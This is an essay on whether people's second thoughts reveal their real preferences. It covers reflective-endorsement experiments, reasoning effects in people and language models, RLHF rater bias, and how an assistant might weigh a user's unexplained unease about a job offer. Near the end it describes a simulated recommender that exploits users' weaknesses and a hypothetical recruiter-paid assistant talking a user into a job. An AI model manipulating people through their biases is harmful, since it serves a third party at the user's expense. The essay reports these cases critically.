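Slovic and Tversky (1974) tested which argument people accept. They gave 29 people imaginary choices of this kind, showed them an argument against what they had chosen, and let them choose again. The most common pattern afterwards was still the one Savage had rejected in himself.

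Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite two larger experiments that confirmed this. In one of them, 147 people chose for real money. At first, 60 of them broke Savage's principle, and 32 of these obeyed it after reading his argument. But of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's, so the number breaking it went from 60 to 61. The choice a person endorses on reflection can therefore depend on which argument they read.

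### Showing people their own conflicts

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid persuasion by confronting people only with their own decisions. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw diagrams of six principles. For each, they said whether they would let the principle choose for them or would rather choose themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a principle they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the principle, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions might determine their pay.

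Under one of the principles, someone who prefers one option out of three should still prefer it when one of the other two is removed. In an example from the experiment, the black lottery gives a 20% chance of $10, the grey one a 40% chance of $6, and the white one a 20% chance of $7. A person might choose black from all three but grey when white is missing. White offers the same chance as black of a smaller prize, so its presence is a poor reason to switch from grey to black.

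On average, about 85% of participants accepted each principle. Only about 11% accepted a reversed version, such as a rule that anyone who picks black from the three must pick grey from the two. But people who had accepted a principle were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it, a difference that chance could explain.

Participants changed their choices to fit the principle in 47% of the 468 conflicts, dropped the principle in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

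The average combines very different rates. People changed their choices to fit the three-option principle in 78% of conflicts, but did so in only 34% of conflicts over independence, a close relative of Savage's principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with the principle and 31% of conflicts with its reverse. They cannot have been recognising errors in both cases, so some of them may just have been deferring to whatever rule was on the screen.

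Participants in the online test also took a test of cognitive reflection, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices in 36% of conflicts and dropped the principle in 17%. Those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% and 30%). This is only a correlation, but it is not what we would expect if careful thought led people to accept independence.

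Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one principle at a time. They found clear evidence in only two of the six cases that people revised more for the real principle than for its reverse. These were the three-option principle and transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

They then repeated the test of the three-option principle online with 451 people. Participants who had broken the principle corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the reversed principle. The difference was real, but in the original laboratory data the two figures had been about 71% and 17%. In the new experiment, participants left most of their violations uncorrected when they reconsidered. Also, 78% of participants accepted the principle and 51% accepted its reverse, so at least 29% must have accepted both, and their approval is weak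 evidence of what they value.

### Whose second thoughts count?

Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a principle and then broken it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that this had biased the results. In their main experiment, 237 people in Bonn considered four principles and reviewed all the related choices, including those that caused no conflict. The experiment did not include reversed versions of the principles, which could have made the real ones look good by comparison.

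The lotteries also gave people a possible reason to break the principles. In one pair, both options offered a 20% chance of €30. The first added a 42% chance of €9 and the second a 38% chance of €9, so the first had the better odds. But the display showed that, one time in five, the first would pay nothing when the second paid €30. Someone who hates the regret of missing out that way might knowingly take the second.

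Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the principle and correcting the choice, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the principle and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. When they excluded everyone who had not accepted the principle at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by roughly 30 percentage points for each principle.

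Leaving out people who never accepted a principle removes those most likely to reject it on purpose, but including them may count indifference as a considered objection. In about 71% of the intentional cases, the person ended with the same view of the principle they started with. Some of these people may have had Allais's kind of reason, while others may simply have preferred to make their own choices.

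### Giving reasons for liking a jam

In these experiments, participants see more the second time than the first. But thinking again often means only trying to explain a feeling, and that can make a judgement worse.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to taste and rate strawberry jams, and compared their ratings with those of trained experts. Students who just rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (the average correlation was .55). Among students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was .11. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Students who analysed their reasons, and students who rated every feature of every course, made choices that matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

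Wilson and Schooler think the two exercises did harm in different ways. Analysing reasons drew attention to poor criteria, which people then used. Rating every feature made the courses seem more alike.

Expert opinion is a questionable standard, because a student who enjoys a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) instead measured participants' own satisfaction, after letting students choose a poster to take home. Students who had to think about their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster from the others, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than the others were. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people focus on features that are easy to put into words, form a new opinion from them and act on it, but that the old feeling later returns.

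A simple model shows when giving reasons should help and when it should hurt. Suppose that a person's enjoyment of a jam is S + U, where S is a quality she can describe and U is one she cannot. The two are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Her quick reaction is S + U plus noise with variance n, while her judgement after giving reasons is S alone. The correlations with her enjoyment are

quick reaction: √(2 / (2 + n))

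judgement after giving reasons: 1/√2 = 0.71

The quick reaction does better when n is 1, at 0.82, equally well when n is 2, and worse when n is 4, at 0.58. Giving reasons removes the noise but also discards U, so it helps only when the noise does more harm than losing U.

This would explain why the effect depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at judging the appeal of advertisements but better at estimating the length of the Amazon. Much of what makes an advertisement appealing is hard to describe. A first guess at the length of a river is mostly noise, and a person can improve it by recalling the size of South America.

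### Is it better not to think at all?

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* quotes Benjamin Franklin advising a friend with a hard decision to spend three or four days listing the points for and against. Some psychologists have recommended almost the opposite. Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) traces the idea to a 2004 article by Ap Dijksterhuis, who proposed that unconscious processes handle complex choices better than deliberation does.

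In a typical experiment, people read a long list of facts about several cars or apartments, one of which has the most good features. Some then think about the choice for a few minutes, while others do an unrelated puzzle. If the theory is right, the people who did the puzzle should choose the best option more often.

Early experiments disagreed. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, looked for conditions that would produce the effect reliably and reported further failures. In 2015, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and a larger team that included van Rijn tested 399 people under the conditions that earlier work had suggested were most favourable. *On making the right choice* reported no advantage for distraction, and its meta-analysis showed that the positive results came from studies too small to be reliable. According to Replication Index, publications on the theory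 have slowly declined since 2011, but citations have continued to rise.

This failure doesn't undermine the jam study. Dijksterhuis claimed that the mind keeps improving a decision while attention is elsewhere, whereas Wilson and Schooler claimed only that asking people for reasons can change which features they use. That could be true even if distraction doesn't improve decisions. The jam study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, though, because it had only 49 participants.

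### When step-by-step reasoning lowers a model's accuracy

Language models provide a separate test of whether putting a judgement into words can lose information. Developers can have the same model answer questions both immediately and after writing out intermediate steps, a method called chain of thought, and compare the accuracy of its answers.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested AI models on tasks that people do worse at when they think in words. On an artificial grammar task like Reber's, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned step by step before answering, was 36 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly. Writing out the steps also lowered models' accuracy at recognising faces and at learning categories with exceptions. On the three other tasks, it improved the models' accuracy or left it unchanged. So verbal reasoning can make people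 worse at a task without making models worse at it.

Those models date from 2024, and newer ones have been tested on different tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) covers operations on letters, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. Qwen3.6-27B did better on some of them with its reasoning mode switched off, while the mode made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons before answering, scored above 99% on two of the tasks. All three models are fairly small, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones.

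*BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning helped models answer questions about what a speaker intends. It hurt on some trick questions about physics and wording, where a model's first answer was sometimes right and further reasoning led away from it. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested models on what people in a story know or believe, longer reasoning was associated with more wrong answers. Hard questions could have caused both the longer reasoning and the errors, but capping the length of the reasoning reduced the errors, which suggests that the length itself caused some of them.

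The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. One explanation, from *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), is that extra steps help when the intermediate conclusions are reliable but mostly add noise when nothing indicates which conclusions are well grounded.

All these tasks have correct answers, so researchers can see when reasoning has made people's answers worse. A person who reconsiders a job offer has no correct answer to check against. If giving reasons has led her away from what she cares about, her revised opinion will feel just as considered as an improved one would.

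### Learning the cause or failing to find a reason

The Louisiana judge and the house buyer would learn different things by thinking again. The judge would learn that football had lengthened the sentence, and could drop the extra days because they weren't based on any information about the offender.

Suppose the buyer disliked the house because of a faint smell of damp that she did not consciously notice. When asked for her reasons, she can list a good kitchen, a fair price and a short walk to the station, but nothing against the house. She decides that her dislike was silly, but she has learned only that she cannot defend it, which she could have said when she first saw the house. She now endorses the house because the features that are easy to name count for more when she has to give reasons.

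Whether a person stands by a reaction after thinking again is therefore strong evidence when she has found out where the reaction came from, and weak evidence when she has found only that she has no argument for it. The students who couldn't say why they condemned Julie and Mark had found only that they lacked an argument, and many gave up reasons they still believed. The conflict between the black and grey lotteries is closer to finding the source of a reaction, because the person can see that the only thing that changed was a third option she did not want.

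Two checks can help with the cases in between. One is to wait and then ask how the person feels without asking why, as Wilson and colleagues did with the posters. The other is to present the best argument on each side. If the person's verdict reverses with each argument, it mainly reflects which one came last. A verdict that stays the same after both is better evidence of what the person wants, though it may still be wrong about the damp.

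### Discarding choices made under bad conditions

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) offered economists another method, one that doesn't rely on what people say about themselves. It starts with all of a person's choices and discards those made under conditions known to impair the way people process information. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking left, although the traffic comes from the right. Nobody takes this as evidence that the visitors want to be run over, and psychologists can show that they were looking in the wrong place without first deciding what they ought to want.

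Among the choices that remain, one option ranks above another if the person never picks the second when both are available. Suppose the woman choosing between a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop always picks the café unless she can smell the doughnuts, in which case she always picks the doughnut shop. If an observer counts all her choices, neither option ranks above the other. Given good evidence that the smell impairs her judgement, the observer can discard the choices she made while smelling them, and the café then ranks first.

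This method still relies on the disputed assumption, but makes it easy to see. Looking the wrong way is plainly a failure to take in the facts, but it is much less clear whether the smell of doughnuts or a bad mood on a house visit impairs judgement. If the observer keeps every doubtful choice, the method may rank very little.

Sprenger (2026) lists the impaired-conditions test among several that economists use to decide whether someone could have chosen better. Other tests are based on whether the person misunderstood what an action leads to, chose inconsistently, or picked an option clearly worse than an available alternative. These tests can give different results. For example, a person who chooses A and D in Allais's problem fails the consistency test but may be calm, attentive and fully aware of the odds.

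### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject an assumption behind much of this work. They say many economists picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone shell, and expect the agent's consistent preferences to appear once the errors are removed. They argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

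Infante and colleagues adapt an example about a cafeteria. A man takes the cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when the fruit is at the front. They see no reason why he must choose the same food every time, even if he had perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. Seeing the cake first may make him want cake more, and wanting something is not an error in logic. If so, he has no "real" preference between the two for an observer to discover.

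Bernheim and Rangel can reply that their method ranks options by actual choices, without requiring hidden preferences. The criticism is a stronger objection to reflective endorsement, which assumes there is one answer to what a person would want if informed. The experiment with Savage's and Allais's arguments suggests that some people have no such answer until they read one of the arguments, and then take their answer from it.

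The criticism also has limits, because showing that some preferences depend on context does not show that all of them do. Someone who steps in front of a bus after looking the wrong way has made a mistake on any account of what she wants. A judge can consistently want football to have no influence on sentences without having a settled view on whether the right sentence is 500 days or 520.

### Reasons and roles instead of preferences

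If people often lack stable preferences, an AI that tries to discover them may be looking for something that doesn't exist. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue for a different target in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They think people construct preferences from their values, reasons and the norms they live by, so a list of preferences leaves out much of what matters. Two people may both prefer to keep an old table, one because it was a grandmother's and the other because a new one costs too much. A free replacement would suit only the second.

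They also argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role rather than maximise anyone's preferences. The people it affects would negotiate and agree on those standards. A system that helps people find homes would then have duties like those of a good buyer's agent, which might include mentioning a flood risk the buyer has not asked about and not pressing her to buy a house she dislikes. The system could carry out both duties without knowing whether she dislikes the house because of damp, echoing footsteps or an argument in the car.

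An approach built on reasons could repeat the problem with the jams if it counted only the reasons people can state. Standards for a role can guard against this by requiring an agent to take a client's unexplained unease seriously, as many good professionals already do. But the standards depend on who helps write them. Huckleberry Finn's neighbours, for example, had agreed on theirs without asking enslaved people like Jim.

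## What should an AI do with a reaction it cannot explain?

A standard for good agents can require an AI to take a client's unexplained unease seriously, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give it. Developers face the same problem when they train models on people's quick ratings, most of which come without reasons. Some researchers give less weight to ratings that look biased, and others try to change how people rate. A third option is to investigate the reaction itself.

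### Giving suspect ratings less weight

Developers usually interpret ratings with the noisy-rational model, using one value of β for every rater and every question. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, gave each rating its own β. A language model acts as a judge. It reads the question, the two possible answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. Then

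β = logistic(k(θ − D)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. On the larger of their two data sets, Horter and colleagues used θ = 0.40 and k = 30.

| Judge's estimate that the rating is biased (D) | Weight of the rating (β) |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.998 |
| 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.002 |

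When β is close to 0, the model learns almost nothing from the rating. D depends on both the question and the rater's answer, so a rater who gets the Linda problem right keeps nearly full weight.

The smaller data set, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. The larger, CogBias, has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases. Horter and colleagues left out one of the 30, stereotyping, because they consider it a social bias rather than a cognitive one. They turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and the answer a biased person would give. They simulated biased raters, rather than using real people, by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one.

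If all the labels share one β, the three biased labels outweigh the correct one whatever its value. If each label has its own β, training favours the correct answer only when the β of its label is more than three times the β of each biased label. A small difference in D can be enough. For example, if D is 0.35 for the correct label and 0.45 for the biased ones, the weights are 0.82 and 0.18, a ratio of 4.5.

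Before any training on these labels, the model chose the correct answer on CogBias 42.4% of the time. Ordinary training lowered this to less than 2%, while training with adjusted weights raised it to 67.6%. On BRU, the model scored about 10% after ordinary training and 49% after training with adjusted weights, though the test had only 21 questions.

The benefit depended almost entirely on the judge. The adjusted weights raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. After the researchers had calibrated the judge on 20 labelled examples of each bias in CogBias, it could tell which of two answers was the biased one about 82% of the time across all the biases. A developer could therefore have ignored the ratings, picked whichever answer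 the judge identified as less biased, and done better than the trained model.

In this test, the ratings contained nothing useful that the judge lacked. A gut reaction matters most when the person has noticed something that the judge has not. Suppose a rater feels that a chatbot's answer is slightly off, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o, and the judge estimates a 60% chance that the rating is biased. That leaves a 40% chance that the rating is sound, but the formula gives it about 1/400 the weight of a rating with a D of 0.2 and does not account for how useful it would be if it were right.

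The judge can also be wrong about what counts as a bias. A list of biases drawn up in 2010 would probably have included belief in the hot hand. A judge that reads only the question and answers will also miss some real distortions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions may systematically change what they reward, and that developers should test for this, but the text doesn't show whether a rater was at the end of a long shift.

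### Changing how people rate

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, kept the algorithm's assumptions and tried to make people's ratings fit them. Participants learned the scoring rules of a game in which a vehicle drives around a grid, collecting coins and losing a point for each move. They then compared pairs of short drives. Some algorithms assume that people prefer the drive that earns more points, while others assume they prefer the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible, even if its reward comes later.

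The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one assumption or the other. They displayed each drive's score on the relevant measure, trained people to work out the score themselves, or changed the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Displaying the scores and training people both shifted ratings towards whichever assumption the researchers had chosen. The new wording, tested with nine people in each group, had a smaller effect that was statistically significant only for the question about immediate outcomes. In most comparisons, an algorithm learned to drive better from ratings that fitted its assumptions.

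Two results were less encouraging. People who learned to judge the quality of decisions in one game and then rated drives in another showed no shift, perhaps because the training had tired them. In a version of the game with an element of chance, one new question significantly moved people towards a way of judging other than the one it was meant to encourage.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could separate the two in their game because they had told players how many points each thing was worth. A woman choosing a job has no such scoring rule. If an interface asks her which offer is the better decision, she may leave out her unease because she can't defend it, much as students who had to give reasons for liking a jam became less aware of what they liked. Her ratings would then fit the algorithm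 better because they no longer contained the information it lacked.

### Investigating one reaction

Suppose a woman has two job offers. One has better pay, a shorter commute and a more senior title, but it makes her uneasy, and she can say only that something about the interview bothered her. She asks an AI assistant which job to take. The research on gut reactions suggests five steps, but they are a synthesis that nobody has tested as a whole.

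1. Ask how she could have learned the reaction.
2. Vary the features that she says are irrelevant.
3. Search for a cue that the record omits.
4. Tell her what has turned up and ask again.
5. Check what happens later.

The first step applies Kahneman and Klein's conditions for a skilled hunch. She has worked under seven managers and found out within months what each was like, so she has had some chance to learn the signs of a bad one, but none to learn which companies will still be in business in ten years. This gives the AI a starting estimate of how far to trust her, but doesn't show whether she is right this time. If her unease expresses a value, such as a dislike of what the company sells, it doesn't need a track record and this step is irrelevant.

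For the second step, suppose she says that neither the stuffy room nor the manager's foreign accent should affect her choice. She could meet the manager again somewhere cooler, and imagine the same conversation in a different accent. Imagining is the weaker test, since people often can't predict how they would react. An experiment is better if one is possible. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) asked people to act as judges and decide which defendants to jail before trial. Participants saw each defendant's criminal record and a mug shot, which the researchers had altered at random to look more or less well groomed. They were more likely to jail defendants who looked unkempt. Because the alterations were random, the difference must have come from the photographs, not the records.

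The simplest variation is to ask the same question twice. If the answers differ widely, the reaction is mostly noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched a public set of chatbot ratings for cases in which someone had rated the same exchange more than once. One person rated a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another data set, a rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, although the requests differed in little but wording.

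A stable reaction may still be mistaken. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks miss people who misunderstand a question the same way every time, and a steady prejudice would also pass these checks. The accent could also explain only part of the woman's unease, and the rest could be a valid warning.

### Finding the missing cue

In the third step, the AI looks for whatever she might have noticed. If there are thousands of decisions to study, an algorithm can help. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained one to predict real judges' decisions from mug shots alone, and the face accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in jailing. To find out which features the algorithm used, they altered photographs to raise or lower its predictions and asked people to describe the difference. People named two features, how well groomed the defendant was and how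 heavy the face looked. Judges' jailing rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters of defendants and by 7 points between the heaviest and lightest faces, compared with only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either feature.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues (2026) used a related approach to extract the features behind people's ratings of chatbots, without listing those features in advance. They found, for example, that users of LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

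One uneasy interview is too little data for an algorithm, so the assistant has to ask questions, and some work better than others. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,396 people who had said how much they valued seven qualities in a chatbot, such as factual accuracy, and then rated its answers. Features that nobody had asked them about, including length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the ratings as the researchers' measures of those seven qualities in the text. Specific complaints were more informative, as people who asked for shorter answers in their written comments did give length less weight when they rated.

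The assistant would therefore do better to ask the woman when in the interview she began to feel uneasy than to ask what matters to her in a job. Suppose she remembers that the manager changed the subject when she asked why the last person had left. The assistant then searches public profiles and finds that three people have held the post in two years. The job description didn't mention this turnover, which is worth knowing about even if it didn't cause her unease. She may have remembered the manager changing the subject only because the assistant asked her to pick a moment. Finding nothing in the search would have been weak evidence against her hunch, because many cues leave no public trace.

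In the fourth step, the assistant tells her about the three departures and any innocent explanation it can find, such as two promotions. If her unease fades when she hears about the promotions, that is better evidence that it was unfounded than her dropping it because she can't justify it.

### The outcomes that nobody sees

The last step is the hardest, as the research on judges shows. By law, the decision to jail someone before trial should depend on the risk the person poses. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore asked whether faces predicted rearrest well enough to justify the judges' use of them. They calculated that, to justify it, the risk of rearrest would have to rise by 1.14 for each one-unit increase in the algorithm's face-based prediction. It rose by 0.61, so they tentatively concluded that the judges were making a mistake.

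That figure comes only from the 77% of defendants whom judges released, since people in jail could not be rearrested. The judges could still be right if faces predicted crime almost five times as strongly among those they jailed, which Ludwig and Mullainathan consider implausible. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, because police may react to faces too.

The woman has the same problem. If she turns the job down, she will never find out what it would have been like, so she won't learn whether her unease was a false alarm and may come to trust it too much. The assistant could check a year later whether whoever took the job is still there. That would be some evidence about the manager, but a person who thrives there may want different things from work. One outcome is also very little evidence about her hunches in general, and it comes too late for this decision.

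### What to do with the remaining doubt

Suppose that after the first four steps the assistant puts the chance that her unease is a true warning at 30%. If the warning is true and she takes the job anyway, she faces a miserable year, which she counts as a loss of 100. If it is false and she turns the job down, she loses 10, because the other offer is nearly as good. The expected losses are

overriding the reaction: 0.3 × 100 = 30

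obeying it: 0.7 × 10 = 7

Obeying the warning is better, even though it is probably false. With these losses, obeying is better whenever the chance that the warning is true is above 10 / (100 + 10), or about 9%. But there may be a third option, such as phoning the last person in the post. If the call would settle the question for a loss of 2 in time and embarrassment, she would lose only that 2 whether or not the warning is true, so the assistant should suggest the call.

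Different stakes give different answers, even though the chance of a true warning is 30% in every row.

| Loss from overriding a true warning | Loss from obeying a false one | Cost of the call | Override | Obey | Call first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 30 | 7 | 2 | Call first |
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 30 | 7 | 8 | Obey |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 3 | 70 | 5 | Override |

The second row might describe a call that could get back to the manager and lose her the offer. In the third row, she could easily leave a bad job after a month but has no other offer.

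Few questions settle a matter completely. Suppose the former employee would criticise the job 80% of the time if the warning is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If the woman follows the employee's verdict, she misses a true warning 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.2) and obeys a false one 7% of the time (0.7 × 0.1). Her expected loss is 0.06 × 100 + 0.07 × 10 = 6.7, compared with 7 if she turns the job down straight away. The call reduces her expected loss by only 0.3, less than the 2 she loses by making it, so it isn't worth making. If the employee would criticise the job 95% of the time when the warning is true, the expected loss would fall to 2.2 and the call would be worth making.

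Researchers have begun to build this rule into AI assistants. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate how much a question would improve the final decision, and ask it only if the improvement outweighed the user's effort. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and level of user effort.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested a similar rule on household tasks, with a language model playing the user. An assistant using the rule satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. In a separate test, where the simulated user could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often calculated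 that asking first would bring no benefit. By the same reasoning, an assistant can add a doubtful job to a list without asking, but should ask before it sends a refusal.

These simulated users knew what they wanted and could say so when asked. Someone with an unexplained reaction may not be able to, so asking them is less informative and less valuable. The assistant also needs estimates of the losses, and the woman is the best person to say how bad a miserable year would be. The 30% is a rough judgement that the assistant should show her. She should follow the feeling at any chance above 9%, so her choice is the same whether the true figure is 20% or 50%.

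### Paternalism, steering and prejudice

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model decides what people really prefer in spite of what they say. They respond that they reinterpret people's ratings only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defence is reasonable for the gambler's fallacy but weaker for biases that psychologists still argue about, and it doesn't help a rater whom the model has misread.

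The woman has more protection than a rater does. She can see the assistant's reasoning and ignore its advice, and she bears most of the consequences herself. The most the assistant can do to override her reaction is recommend the job. A rater never finds out that a formula has cut the weight of their rating almost to zero. Developers could return a sample of these ratings to the raters, explain the suspected bias, and ask whether they stand by their choice.

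Asking is also risky, because a question can change the answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that even a small change of wording can shift people's ratings, and not always in the intended direction. If an assistant asks the woman "Was it the accent?", she may adopt that explanation because it was suggested to her. It is safer to record her reaction first, then ask open questions, and suggest causes last.

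An AI that has learned someone's biases can also exploit them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulated a service that recommends videos to 150 users. Whether a user finished a video depended partly on how well it suited their preferences and partly on tricks such as cliffhangers. A system that had information on users' preferences and weaknesses, and optimised for finished videos, got them to finish about 77% but left them worse off on average than if they had done something else, with a score of −2.4. A system that recommended the videos they would like best got them to finish only 46%, but their score was +3.

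The danger doesn't depend on the exact figures, which follow from how Gorman and Armstrong set up the simulation. An assistant paid by recruiters could learn that the woman gives in when someone points out that she has no reasons, and use this to talk her into the job. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is better for an AI to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases first and work out the values from behaviour. That is difficult because behaviour alone doesn't distinguish values from biases, and people's own reports are incomplete. An assistant that needs to know someone's biases should at least have nothing to gain from what that person chooses.

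An AI that defers to unexplained reactions may also indulge prejudice. If the woman's unease disappears when she imagines the manager with a local accent, she may decide not to act on it. Gorman and Armstrong give the wish to be rid of one's unconscious prejudices as an example of a normative assumption. But not everyone has that wish, and someone who thinks an accent is a good reason to distrust a manager will pass every check that relies on their own standards. Developers sometimes apply their own standard instead. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, the resulting model's safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance.

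The case for an outside standard is stronger when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose the manager is the one with the unexplained unease, about an applicant who looks best on paper, and the chance of a true warning is again 30%. The company's own losses might be the same as before, 100 for hiring the wrong person and 10 for settling for the second choice. Counting only those, the expected loss is 7 from obeying the feeling and 30 from overriding it. But an applicant whom the manager wrongly rejects also loses something. If that loss is 60, the total loss from obeying a false warning is 70, and the expected loss from obeying rises to 0.7 × 70 = 49. The manager should now override the feeling or, better, give the applicant a trial task that could show whether the unease is justified.
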